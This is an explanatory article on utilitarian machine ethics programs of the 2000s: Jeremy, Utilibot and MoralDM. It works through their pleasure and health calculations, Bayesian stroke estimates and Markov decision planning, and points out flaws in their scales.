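# Utilitarian machine ethics programs of the 2000s: Jeremy, Utilibot and MoralDM

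## Why did machine ethics begin with utilitarianism?

Machine ethics is the attempt to enable computers and robots to make their own moral decisions. The field took shape around the turn of the century, and several of its early projects took their moral standard from utilitarianism, the family of theories that judge acts right or wrong by the good and harm they cause. Jeremy, described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006), is a working program that asks a user to estimate the pleasure and displeasure each possible action would bring, then recommends the action with the best total. Utilibot, described in *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), remained a design for a household robot that would choose its actions to protect the health of the person it served. MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani and colleagues built and described in 2008, combines a count of the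 lives at stake with values that people refuse to trade away. It was designed to predict people's moral judgments rather than to prescribe the right one.

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the available one that produces the most good for everyone affected, each counted equally. Hedonistic act utilitarianism adds that pleasure is the only good and displeasure the only bad, so the right act is the one with the greatest net pleasure, meaning expected pleasure minus expected displeasure, summed over everyone affected. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the theory its classic form in the late eighteenth century and after whom the program Jeremy is named, called this "moral arithmetic". Because nobody knows for certain what an act will lead to, the calculation has to include probabilities. An act's expected utility is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by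 its probability, added up over all the outcomes. An act with an 80 percent chance of 2 units of pleasure and a 20 percent chance of 1 unit of displeasure has an expected utility of 1.4, so it is better than an act that is certain to bring 1 unit of pleasure.

An agent can choose an act only by its probable results, which may differ from its actual results. Anderson and colleagues define utilitarianism as ranking actions by the net pleasure they will probably bring. Cloos reaches a similar position by separating the criterion of rightness, which is whatever makes an act right, from the decision procedure, which is the method an agent uses to choose an act. He uses expected utility as the decision procedure. On that view, an agent can choose well and still do the wrong thing through bad luck.

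### Ethics for machines

Computer ethics, an older field, deals with the people who build and use computers, and with matters such as privacy, security and the copying of digital work. Anderson and Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, describe machine ethics as developing ethics for machines, rather than for the people who use them. In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2005) argued that a designer who builds limits into a machine according to the designer's own principles is still doing computer ethics, because the designer does all the moral reasoning. On her account, machine ethics starts when the machine itself contains a principle, or contains examples and a learning procedure for extracting one, and uses that principle to guide its actions. The sign of this is that the machine can judge a dilemma that is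 new to it.

The argument for such machines rested on how little their makers could foresee. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) point out in *Why Machine Ethics?* that hundreds of engineers in different companies contribute to one system, and that perhaps no one person fully grasps how the whole will respond to new inputs. Their leading example was the driverless train, already common at airports. If its computer has the information that five workers are on one track and a child is on the other, should that affect the steering? The trains of 2006 could not take it into account. Colin Allen had a less serious experience of his own when he drove from Texas to California without using a particular credit card, then found it blocked when he tried to buy petrol near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home, and it took a phone call to a person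 to lift the flag.

In an interview in *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) recall that when they started, the prevailing view was that machine ethics was science fiction. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, says the project originally had to give evidence that autonomous systems can raise ethical concerns before they are fully developed, that ethics can be represented and computed, and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does. The second claim had the most influence on which theory they programmed.

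The philosopher James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* supplied terms that many in the field adopted. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design, like a cash machine that gives out the right amount or an aircraft device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct, applies them to different situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommended aiming for explicit agents, since he considered implicit agents too modest a goal and full agents too ambitious. The Andersons said they were trying to create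 explicit agents.

Cloos made a similar complaint about an existing home robot, though he didn't use Moor's terms. The makers of the Care-O-bot, an assistant for elderly and disabled people, had made it safe with redundant sensors, an assessment of the consequences of system failure, and limits on its movement during certain actions. Cloos called this "hard coding" safety. He wanted a robot that could decide, whatever the task, which action best promoted human safety. By Moor's standard, though, the utilitarian projects are rather weak examples of explicit agency. Jeremy applies a principle, but only to sets of estimates that a user has typed in.

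A designer who wants an explicit agent can work top-down or bottom-up. Top-down design means choosing an ethical theory and programming the software to rank options by it. Bottom-up design means using a learning method to produce moral competence from cases or experience, without choosing a theory in advance; Allen and colleagues mention genetic algorithms and associative learning. They doubted the top-down approach because applying philosophers' principles often leads to incompatible actions, or to none, and some principles look impossible to compute because the consequences of any action are essentially limitless. They also doubted the bottom-up approach because its natural model is the way children acquire morality, which is hardly reliable in humans. Jeremy and Utilibot are about as purely top-down as a program can be, since each applies a single principle by calculating a sum.

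### From Gips's robot to the 2005 symposium

The idea of a consequentialist robot, one that judges actions by their results, is much older than these programs. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), a paper for a workshop on "android epistemology", the Boston College computer scientist James Gips asked what top-level instructions a free-ranging robot should have. He dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which require robots to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. He called them "laws for slaves" and wanted robots that behaved more like ethical people, so he went through the standard ethical theories to see which of them a machine could use.

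To reason by consequences, a robot would need a way of describing the situation in the world, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting the situation that each action would bring about, and a method of evaluating how good that situation is. Gips did not play down the difficulty of prediction, but he located the ethics in the evaluation. Most consequentialist evaluations, he observed, have the same form:

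$$\sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person $i$ receives, and $w_i$ is the weight that person carries. The formula gives ethical egoism if one's own weight is 1 and everyone else's is 0, altruism if one's own weight is 0 and the others' are positive, and utilitarianism if all the weights are equal. One could also give extra weight to people who are badly off, to answer the complaint that utilitarianism is unjust. Gips suspected that most people in practice give extra weight to those they know. The formula does not settle who gets a weight, and Gips asked about fetuses, people in terminal comas, whales and robots.

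Gips did not endorse utilitarianism. He thought consequentialist theories faced "a tremendous problem of measurement", because it was unclear how anyone could predict people's pleasure or well-being in a way that could be added up or even compared. This was a problem even though such theories might seem at first glance the most "scientific" and the easiest to put into a robot. Gips saw more hope in systems of rules, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten ("Don't kill", "Keep your promise" and so on), but admitted that conflicts between rules would be hard to resolve. He did notice one odd advantage of a utilitarian machine. A person who followed the theory full-time would have to weigh every restaurant dinner against feeding starving children. Few people could live like that, but a robot could, though people might not like the results. Gips described the paper as speculative,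 and it came with no program.

In July 2004 the Andersons and Chris Armen, a computer scientist at Amherst College, presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop on agent organizations held by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in San Jose. A year later, Cloos cited it for the view that act utilitarianism lends itself to quantification and is therefore "a natural choice" for a machine. He was presumably easy to persuade, since decision theory, the standard account in artificial intelligence of how to choose under uncertainty, already had agents maximise expected utility. A designer who equated utility with human well-being could use the existing tools nearly unchanged.

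The AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics followed in 2005, with the Andersons and Armen as editors of its papers. The nineteen papers in the AAAI (2005) proceedings include Cloos's on Utilibot and one by the Andersons and Armen on implementing two action-based theories. These were hedonistic act utilitarianism and W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger obligation overrides them in the case at hand. Within about a year of the workshop, the field's best-known utilitarian programmers had implemented a rival theory alongside utilitarianism. Other papers cover deontological machine ethics (deontological theories judge an act by something other than its consequences) and the mechanisation of deontic logic, the logic of obligation. There were few working systems for any theory. According to Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*,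 the field was still largely philosophical reflection, with a few experiments.

### Four tests for a theory

The Andersons considered only action-based theories, which determine what to do in a dilemma, and left aside theories about what sort of character to have. Anderson and colleagues then set four tests for a theory. It is consistent if it never makes the same action, in the same circumstances, both right and wrong. It is complete if it gives an answer in any ethical dilemma. It is practical if an agent can follow it. It agrees with intuition if the actions it requires and forbids match the judgments of expert ethicists.

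Hedonistic act utilitarianism does well on consistency and completeness because it reduces every action to one number. In any finite set of actions, at least one has the highest number, and if two share it, both are correct under the theory. The Andersons and Armen were more cautious about practicality. They claimed that the theory "can be made practical" given the same data a human would need to follow it. Whether anyone could get such data was a separate dispute. They thought an ideal program with this data might even do better than a person, because it would do the arithmetic strictly where people tend to estimate, its programmers could make it impartial, and it could consider all the possible actions.

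Rival theories looked much harder to program. Ross's theory has seven duties and no method for settling conflicts among them, so in a hard case one duty can make an action right while another makes it wrong, leaving the agent without an answer. Ross advised consulting intuition, but Anderson and colleagues objected that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing. Gips had already guessed that Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, would be tough to implement. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson say that making ethics computable means choosing a theory or approach with some merit and then making it precise enough to program. Bentham had done much of the work of making utilitarianism precise two centuries earlier.

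However, consistency, completeness and practicality are weaker requirements than they seem. If an agent gives itself a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0 in Gips's formula, the result is egoism, which is as consistent and complete as utilitarianism and easier to follow, since there is only one person's pleasure to estimate. Any theory that maximises a single quantity will meet these requirements about as well. Only agreement with intuition can distinguish a good theory from a bad one with the same mathematical form. As the Andersons and Armen acknowledged, most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism fails this requirement, because it can permit violating one person's rights for the sake of greater total pleasure.

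So they programmed a theory that they did not think was true. Susan Leigh Anderson had written in 2005 that implementing just any theory, with no claim that it is the right one, was "surely not particularly worthwhile" unless one was practising in order to learn how to program ethics at all. The Andersons' later explanations fit that exception. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 *Scientific American* article for general readers, grants that most ethicists doubt the theory and says that it at least shows a plausible ethical theory to be computable in principle. *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) calls utilitarianism "ideally suited to the task" because Bentham had described it as arithmetic. The Andersons had moved on by then, but these explanations don't look like hindsight, since the 2006 article already describes utilitarianism as the one theory that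 clearly attempts to make ethics computable. A single computable theory is enough to answer someone who holds that ethics cannot be computed, even if few philosophers accept that theory. The sceptic could fairly reply that the example shows only that computers can do arithmetic, which nobody had doubted.

Before a machine can add up utilities, it must do the harder tasks on Gips's list, which are describing the situation, generating possible actions and predicting their effects. The Andersons and Armen avoided these tasks by building an ethical advisor, a program that recommends an action to a person, who supplies the facts and makes the decision. Gips had suggested the same idea. An advisor can serve a small group of people in a limited range of circumstances, the public would probably accept it more readily than a machine that acts on its own, and it can pass contentious cases back to its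 user. Susan Leigh Anderson added another reason. If a machine follows a theory in which everybody counts, it needs to know whether it counts too, but this question doesn't arise for an advisor on dilemmas between human beings. Jeremy's user describes the situation, lists the actions and estimates their effects, so Jeremy only has to evaluate them. Cloos wanted a robot that would do all of these tasks itself in someone's kitchen.

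## How did Jeremy calculate the right action?

Jeremy's calculation is short enough to do on paper. As Anderson and colleagues describe it, the program prompts the user to describe an action and name one person it would affect. The user then chooses from fixed lists to estimate roughly how much pleasure or displeasure the action would give that person and how likely that result is. The user does the same for everyone else the action affects, and then for every other action under consideration. Each estimate stands for a number.

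| Amount of pleasure | Value | Likelihood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Not pleasurable or displeasurable | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. The net pleasure of an action is therefore

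$$\sum_i v_i\,\ell_i$$

where $v_i$ is the pleasure value for person $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the likelihood value. This is Gips's formula with every weight set to 1 and each person's pleasure multiplied by its likelihood. The program then displays the action with the highest total. If several actions share the highest total, it displays them all.

Each person can add one of only thirteen amounts to an action's total, from −1.6 to 1.6, so ties are more likely in Jeremy than in life. A somewhat pleasurable, very likely outcome for one person scores 0.8. Very pleasurable but not very likely outcomes for two people score 0.4 each, also totalling 0.8. Jeremy would recommend both actions, though the real pleasures are unlikely to be exactly equal.

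The screen accepts one amount and one likelihood for each person, but the theory counts all the pleasure and displeasure that the person is likely to receive. The earlier example, an 80 percent chance of 2 units of pleasure and a 20 percent chance of 1 unit of displeasure, should come to 1.4. A user who enters it as very pleasurable and very likely gets 1.6, because the program leaves out the bad outcome, in effect treating it as neutral. Entering the same person twice might restore the missing −0.2. Otherwise, the user has to do part of the program's calculation mentally, for example by weighing the pain of a treatment against the patient's recovery before picking a level.

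### A worked example

Suppose a volunteer has a free Saturday. She can drive Ruth, an elderly neighbour who rarely leaves home, to the sea, or she can build a den for the three children next door. She thinks Ruth would very likely find the trip very pleasurable. She thinks the children are only somewhat likely to find the den somewhat pleasurable, because she is not very good at carpentry. To keep the calculation simple, she enters nothing for herself or for whoever misses out.

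| Action | Calculation | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|
| Drive Ruth to the sea | 1 person × 2 × 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Build the den | 3 people × 1 × 0.5 | 1.5 |

Jeremy recommends the sea by a margin of 0.1. If the programmers had scored "somewhat likely" as 0.6, the den would have won with 1.8, and any figure above about 0.53 reverses the verdict. Lowering "very pleasurable" from 2 to 1.8 also reverses it, by cutting Ruth's score to 1.44. In both cases the verdict changes even though the volunteer's judgments stay the same. The everyday meaning of "somewhat likely" doesn't favour 0.5 over 0.6, and Anderson and colleagues give no reason for their choice.

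The five levels of pleasure are a ranking in words, which shows that "very pleasurable" is more than "somewhat pleasurable" but not how much more. Scoring them 2 and 1 assumes that one is exactly twice the other, and Jeremy needs that assumption to compare the effect on Ruth with the effects on three children. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a teaching page on Bentham's method, also treats intensity as a ranking and calls quantifying pleasure the method's major problem.

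Some verdicts would be the same whatever numbers Jeremy used. If two actions affected the same people with the same likelihoods, and everyone got more pleasure from the first, the first would win whether "very pleasurable" scored 2 or 20. Nobody needs a program to decide such a case, though. The numbers matter when one person gains at another's expense, or when a large pleasure for one person must be weighed against small pleasures for several, as in most moral dilemmas that call for a utilitarian sum.

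### How long the pleasure lasts

Bentham listed seven things to estimate: intensity, duration, certainty, nearness in time, fecundity (the chance that more of the same feeling follows), purity (the chance that the opposite feeling doesn't follow) and extent (the number of people affected). Jeremy covers intensity, certainty and extent, though rather roughly, and its screen has no question about duration.

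The Andersons knew that the theory asks for more. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, accept that a follower of the theory would probably need a scale for both intensity and duration. They had already set out a fuller algorithm in 2007, which takes three inputs for each person affected by each action:

$$\text{total net pleasure}=\sum_i \left(\text{intensity}_i\times\text{duration}_i\times\text{probability}_i\right)$$

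Intensity could run from 2 to −2, as in Jeremy, and they suggested measuring duration in days. If Ruth's pleasure lasts for the day of the trip and the den stands for a week, the sea still scores 1.6, but the den scores 3 × 1 × 7 × 0.5 = 10.5. The sea had led by a tenth of a point, and now the den's score is more than six times as high. A user of Jeremy could try to allow for the longer pleasure by calling the den "very pleasurable". That would raise the den's score to 3.0 and give the right winner, but the scale cannot express anything seven times as good.

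It isn't certain whether any version of Jeremy took duration as an input. Anderson and colleagues describe the program in 2006 as an implementation of the theory with "simplified input requirements", and duration seems to be one of the inputs they left out. They probably didn't add duration to the theory later, because in 2007 they credited the three-part formula to their 2005 symposium paper. Most likely, the three-part formula was their statement of the theory, and the working program used two of its terms.

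The formula limits intensity to 2 but puts no limit on duration, so a mild experience will outweigh an extreme one if it lasts long enough. Thirty years of a somewhat displeasurable noise from next door scores −10,950, before allowing for probability, while ten days of agony scores −20. Few people would agree that the noise is over five hundred times worse. To avoid that result, a designer would need a much longer scale of intensity and some reason for each number on it.

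### Deaths, remote risks and other people's feelings

Jeremy's lowest score is −2, so a user can rate a death no lower than a miserable afternoon. Suppose an action would very likely kill one man and very likely give three other people a very pleasurable afternoon. It scores 3 × 1.6 − 1.6, which is 3.2. Jeremy recommends this action over leaving everyone alone, which scores only 1.6 for the man carrying on with a life he enjoys very much.

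The fault here lies in Jeremy's scales. Hedonistic act utilitarianism does not rate three good afternoons above a life, though critics often complain that it would allow killing one person to save several. The three-part formula gives 11,680 for forty more years that the man finds only somewhat pleasurable, at a likelihood of 0.8, and 4.8 for the afternoons, even if each counts as a full day.

Jeremy's likelihood scores are also limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, so a certainty scores the same as a four-in-five chance. Suppose the drive to the sea carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing the volunteer, and she enters herself as a person affected. "Very displeasurable" and "not very likely" give −0.4, which lowers the total for the sea to 1.2, and Jeremy recommends the den. On the program's own scale of pleasure, the risk should have lowered the total by only 0.000002, so Jeremy has overstated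 it by a factor of 200,000. She would do better to leave it out, but then she has to decide which risks are large enough to count, and leaving out a one-in-fifty risk of death would be a serious mistake.

Jeremy also scores everyone's feelings on the same scale, so "very pleasurable" is worth 2 for both Ruth and a child. Counting people equally does not require this, because the theory gives equal weight to each unit of pleasure, whoever feels it. If a day at the sea would give Ruth far more pleasure than anything could give the children, her pleasure should get more units than theirs.

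The assumption still has some merit, because nobody has an agreed way to compare the strength of two people's feelings, and a common maximum stops one person from dominating the total. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gets so much more pleasure from everything than other people that utilitarianism would give it all the resources. In Jeremy, the monster could score no more than 2, like anyone else. Many people would call that fair, but the limit is a moral decision built into the scale and doesn't follow from Bentham's principle.

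### Is the machine better at it than a person?

The Andersons and Armen wrote that "an ideal version" of a program like Jeremy would have the advantages of strict arithmetic, impartiality and attention to every possible action. How many of these advantages the actual program had matters because other writers have taken up the claim. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites the Andersons' work as showing that utilitarianism can be implemented, then describes machine computation of utility as more reliable than "human moral arithmetic could ever be".

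The claim about arithmetic is true of Jeremy. People who try to follow the theory tend to guess which action would do the most good overall, while Jeremy makes them estimate each person's share separately and then adds the shares correctly. Five options and a dozen people would require sixty products, and a tired person could easily lose track. But the user's estimates are still guesses. In the volunteer's case, the chosen action won by 0.1, and one of the inputs could as reasonably have been 0.6 as 0.5.

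The Andersons write in Scientific American that people tend to favour themselves and "those near and dear" to them, which often makes them poor judges. Jeremy's formula treats every name alike, but the user supplies the names and the estimates and can be partial in both. Suppose Ruth is the volunteer's aunt, and a neutral observer would call the trip only somewhat pleasurable for her. The impartial total is 0.8, and the den should win. If the volunteer rates her aunt's pleasure one level higher, the score doubles, just as it would if her aunt had a weight of 2 in Gips's formula. She may do this without realising it. Leaving someone off the list amounts to giving that person a weight of 0, and the program can't detect the omission.

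Jeremy considers only the actions that the user types in. It cannot suggest, for example, that the volunteer take Ruth and the three children to the sea together. If that trip were very pleasurable but only somewhat likely to go well for the children, it would score 1.6 + 3 × 1.0, or 4.6, nearly three times the total for taking Ruth alone. If every listed action does more harm than good, Jeremy cannot point out that doing nothing would be better unless the user has listed that as an action. In their 2007 account the Andersons imagined an advisor that would prompt its user to think of alternatives and of everyone each alternative would affect. Such a program would be useful even to someone who ignored its arithmetic, but the user would still have to come up with the alternatives.

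They added that speed could matter for people such as the US president or the head of a large company, whose actions affect so many others that working out the totals takes a long time. A computer can add up a million products almost instantly, but Jeremy's input screen would require two million entries for a choice between two policies that each affect a million people. At ten seconds an entry, that is about 231 days of nonstop typing.

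The Andersons' point that people would need the same data answers the objection that machines in particular cannot be utilitarians. It is less persuasive as evidence that a machine would do better than a person. The three advantages require a system that finds its own options and makes its own fair estimates, and Jeremy relies on a person for both.

### Why they built an advisor first

The designers' practical reasons for starting with an advisor only partly apply to Jeremy. The medical advisor they went on to build serves a small group in limited circumstances, but Jeremy accepts any action and any list of people. Jeremy also cannot pass contentious cases back to its user, because it has no way to identify them. It selects one action in every dilemma unless the totals are equal, in which case it leaves the choice open.

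The designers' point about public acceptance applies better, since leaving the decision to the user preserves the idea that only human beings are moral agents. It also gives some protection against the program's mistakes, though the designers did not list this as a reason. A user would presumably ignore Jeremy if it recommended a killing for the sake of three pleasant afternoons, but no one would be there to overrule a robot that acted on the same scales.

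Jeremy could hardly have worked without a person to supply the facts. The Andersons treated gathering facts as a problem for artificial intelligence in general, separate from working out the right action once the facts are available. That separation is reasonable for testing whether a theory can be computed at all, but Jeremy's success is little evidence that a program could gather the facts itself.

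Anderson and colleagues ultimately wanted machines that follow ethical principles themselves, and they saw advisors as a way to find out how far ethics can be computed in particular areas. Once ethicists were comfortable with the results in an area, designers could in principle build the same ethics into machines working there, though Anderson and colleagues expected that step to be more contentious. In their 2021 interview, they explain that they purposely kept to immediate, practical concerns in the hope of persuading some of those who regarded the whole subject as science fiction.

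## How was Utilibot meant to measure well-being and choose actions?

A person typed in the numbers Jeremy used, but a household robot would have to obtain its own, so Cloos needed a kind of good that a machine could measure. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that robots could not obey Asimov's laws because nobody could build one perceptive enough to recognise "injury" or "harm" in real situations. Cloos replied that a robot could begin to act ethically without understanding moral ideas if its designers gave it concrete quantities to consider.

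He used the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's definition of well-being, the degree to which a person is "fully functioning", and treated health, safety and life as the basis of functioning. The user would wear a CPOD, a wireless monitor from NASA that measures heart rhythm (as an electrocardiogram, or ECG), blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen, and would fill in a long medical questionnaire on family history, past illnesses, medicines and habits such as smoking. A short period of monitoring would then set a personal baseline.

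Software called Wellnet, short for "well-being software network", would turn this information into actions. Its User Network and Environment Network would estimate the state of the person and of the house. A Decision Network would add the robot's possible actions and the value of their outcomes, and the Wellnet Planner would work out what to do in every situation the robot might face.

### Estimating the chance of a stroke

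The User Network and the Environment Network are both Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects. Each node stands for something that may or may not be true, such as "has hypertension", "is having a stroke" or "has a numb arm", and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its causes. Once the designers have filled in the tables, the program can use symptoms that the robot observes to calculate how likely a hidden cause is.

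Cloos used stroke as his main example. The figures in the tables would come from medical experts, case studies and statistical reports, and the program would adjust them to the user's questionnaire answers. He cited findings that hypertension multiplies the risk of stroke by four, and that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, multiplies it by about five. He wrongly explained P(Stroke | Hypertension) as the probability that hypertension is a risk factor for stroke. It means the probability of a stroke in someone who has hypertension, which is the figure the program needs.

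Cloos gave no worked example, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that Ruth, the elderly neighbour from the earlier example, owns a Utilibot. For a woman of her age with normal blood pressure, the chance of a stroke starting in any given hour is 1 in 800,000. Ruth has hypertension, so her chance is 1 in 200,000. Her ECG now shows a pattern that appears in 60 percent of strokes and in 0.1 percent of ordinary hours. Because the pattern is 600 times as common in a stroke, it raises the odds to 0.003 to 1, which still means more than 300 false alarms for each real stroke. The robot asks whether she feels numb anywhere, and she says her arm does. If numbness occurs in half of all strokes and in 0.5 percent of ordinary hours, her answer raises the odds another hundredfold, to 0.3 to 1, or a probability of 23 percent. For a woman of Ruth's age with normal blood pressure, the same evidence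 would give a probability of only 7 percent.

Multiplying the two pieces of evidence assumes that they are independent apart from their common cause. If numbness and the ECG pattern shared another cause, such as a medicine Ruth takes, the network would need a node for it. Without one, the network would count the same evidence twice.

A single network describes one moment, so Cloos wanted to use dynamic Bayesian networks, which repeat the network at intervals and link each copy to the next. They need starting probabilities, a transition model (how likely each state of health is to follow another) and a sensor model (how likely each reading is in each state). To keep the estimates current, he chose particle filtering. The program holds thousands of guesses about Ruth's condition and updates each one using the transition model. It then discards guesses that fit the latest readings badly and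 copies those that fit well. The estimated probability that she is having a stroke is the share of guesses in which she is having one.

Cloos rightly called the method highly efficient, but it can handle rare events badly. With 10,000 guesses and a 1 in 200,000 chance of a stroke each hour, no new guess would include a stroke in about nineteen hours out of twenty. In those hours the program would put the probability of a stroke at zero whatever the ECG showed, because it can only copy guesses it already has. Programmers can avoid this by assigning some guesses to rare but dangerous states.

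The Environment Network applies the same methods to the house. The robot would identify products with a bar-code scanner or radio tags, look up poisons in a toxicology database and watch for gases such as carbon monoxide. The network would use the resulting probabilities, such as the chance of a fall given a wet kitchen floor, to map the hazards in the house. Falls, poisoning, and fires or burns were the leading causes of fatal accidents in American homes, and Cloos picked chores that could lead to each of them: mopping the floor, spraying the kitchen worktop and making tea.

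### A scale from death to perfect vital signs

The Decision Network is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for actions and utilities. It combines the health and hazard estimates with information about the robot's position and state, and draws possible actions from a library of tasks. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, heating water for tea requires water and a hot stove, and produces hot water. The network predicts and scores the state that each action would bring about.

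If Ruth seems to be having a stroke, the robot can phone the emergency services, give her a chewable aspirin, put an oxygen mask on her and send her vital signs to the hospital. Cloos described these actions as "non-threatening", but the aspirin may be dangerous. Roughly one American stroke in eight comes from bleeding rather than a blocked artery, and aspirin can make bleeding worse, so doctors want a brain scan first. A decision network could weigh that risk if it had separate nodes for the two kinds of stroke, but Cloos's example has only one stroke node, and none of the CPOD's readings would reliably distinguish the two.

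To score the outcomes, Cloos proposed a scale on which −1000 represents death and +1000 represents optimal vital signs. If a temperature above 108°F is fatal, then 108°F and above gets −1000. A temperature of 104°F, a high fever, "may receive a utility of -800". Cloos wrote that the scale is not arbitrary because vital-sign values apply to the species as a whole; optimal blood pressure, for example, is 120/80.

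His own example counts against him, because a straight line from +1000 at the normal temperature of 98.6°F to −1000 at 108°F gives about −150 at 104°F, not −800. To reach −800 at 104°F, the score has to drop 1,800 points over the first 5.4 degrees and only 200 over the last 4, which makes going from health to a high fever nine times as bad as going from a high fever to death.

An agent that maximises expected utility will act on those proportions. Suppose a medicine would cure Ruth's fever four times in five and kill her one time in five. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 1000 − 0.2 × 1000 = 600, and the fever scores −800, so the robot would give it to her. It would do the same on the straight line. Most people recover from a fever of 104°F and would refuse the medicine. The planner could soften the result by looking ahead to Ruth's recovery, but Cloos didn't specify how far ahead it should look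 or how much weight to give later states.

Biology can show that a body temperature of 104°F is worse than 100°F, and roughly where on the scale death begins. But it can't determine how much worse one state is than another, because that depends on what people would give up to avoid the worse one. Health economists ask people directly, for example what risk of death they would accept for a cure. They use the answers to calculate quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the person's health. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) mention this as one measure a consequentialist machine could use, and warn that a different measure can give a different outcome.

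Cloos couldn't list every combination of vital signs, so he grouped outcomes by their attributes and treated the repeated damage of a second stroke as cumulative negative utility. But the scale stops at −1000, and two injuries at −600 each would add up to −1200, which is worse than death. The designers would need a formula that levels off near −1000.

Vital signs also miss a good deal about a person's health. A woman on an exercise bike has a fast pulse and a raised temperature, so she would seem ill if judged by resting values. If Ruth broke her hip, her pulse and blood pressure would jump, but treatment could return both to normal, and her score with them, long before she could walk.

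### Planning when to mop

Cloos wanted the robot to learn the user's habits from past observation and her electronic calendar, and to mop when she was least likely to walk through the wet kitchen. Suppose a fall subtracts 600 points and a clean floor adds 5. If the robot mops now, while Ruth is up and about, the chance of a fall is 0.02. If it waits for her afternoon nap, the chance is 0.001, but the delay subtracts 1 point.

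| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mop now | 5 − 600 × 0.02 | −7 |
| Wait, then mop | 5 − 600 × 0.001 − 1 | 3.4 |
| Never mop | | 0 |

Waiting is best, but a robot that looked only one step ahead would not discover this. It would value mopping at −7, doing nothing at 0, and waiting an hour at −1, so it would never clean the floor. Cloos saw this limit in the Decision Network, which can find the best single action but not the best sequence. He therefore had the Wellnet Planner turn the problem into a Markov decision process.

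A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the robot got there. A policy is a complete set of instructions that gives one action for every state. Under a given policy, the long-term value of a state $s$ is

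$$U(s)=R(s)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,U(s')$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for being in that state, $a$ is the action that the policy gives for it, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. Textbook versions usually also shrink later values by a discount factor, which keeps endless sums finite.

Policy iteration finds the best policy by starting with any policy and improving it. Suppose the robot starts with the policy of mopping at once, whether Ruth is up or napping. The state in which she is up is worth −7, and the state in which she is napping is worth 3.4, after subtracting 1 for the delay. The program checks whether a different action would do better in either state. While Ruth is up, waiting leads to a state worth 3.4, which is better than −7, so the program changes that instruction to "wait". It recalculates the values, checks again, finds nothing left to improve,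 and stops. The same procedure works with thousands of states.

Uncertainty about the nap lowers the plan's value. If the kitchen has only an even chance of becoming quiet each hour, Ruth's robot will wait two hours on average, and the value drops to 2.4. If the chance is one in five, the value is −0.6, and the best policy is to leave the floor dirty.

Cloos also let the robot ask questions, such as whether the user would be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. Suppose the 0.02 risk combines a 40 percent chance that Ruth walks through and a 5 percent chance that she slips if she does. If she says no, the robot can mop at once for 5 points. If she says yes, it can wait and get 3.4. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average is 4.36, so asking gains nearly a point and is worthwhile if it annoys her less than that.

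The choice to wait is much less sensitive to the assigned values than Jeremy's choice of the sea over the den. The value of a clean floor appears in both sums and cancels out, and the robot would still wait as long as a fall subtracted more than about 53 points. That value matters when there is no quiet hour to wait for, say because Ruth spends all day in her kitchen. The robot must then mop around her or not mop at all. With a clean floor worth 5 points, it doesn't mop, but if the designers had set the value at 13, it would mop and accept a one-in-fifty chance of a fall.

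Cloos's scale could not supply either figure, because mopping has no effect on anyone's blood pressure. He left trade-offs such as speed against safety to the rewards that designers set when they specify the Markov decision process. In an emergency, for example, finding the phone or the person would have a high positive reward and every other state a high negative one, so that the robot would not take a needlessly long route. He gave a negative reward to spraying cleaner while food is on the worktop, and training would connect that reward with the harm of eating the food later. This comes close to the "hard coding" of safety that he had criticised in the Care-O-bot, although a Utilibot could at least weigh the rule against other considerations.

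The planner also had a more basic problem. An ordinary Markov decision process requires the current state to be known, while the User Network supplies only probabilities. Cloos expected a laboratory home full of sensors to let version 1.0 observe every relevant state, but no sensor in the house would show a stroke directly. If the planner simply used the likeliest state, it would treat Ruth's 23 percent chance of a stroke as no stroke, and the robot would go on mopping. The Decision Network would phone for help. If an untreated stroke is 500 points worse than a treated one and a needless call loses 5 points, calling has an expected gain of 115 points and an expected loss of about 4.

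The usual remedy is a partially observable Markov decision process, which chooses actions based on the probability of each possible state. Cloos planned to include one in version 2.0.

### From one person's pulse to two people's happiness

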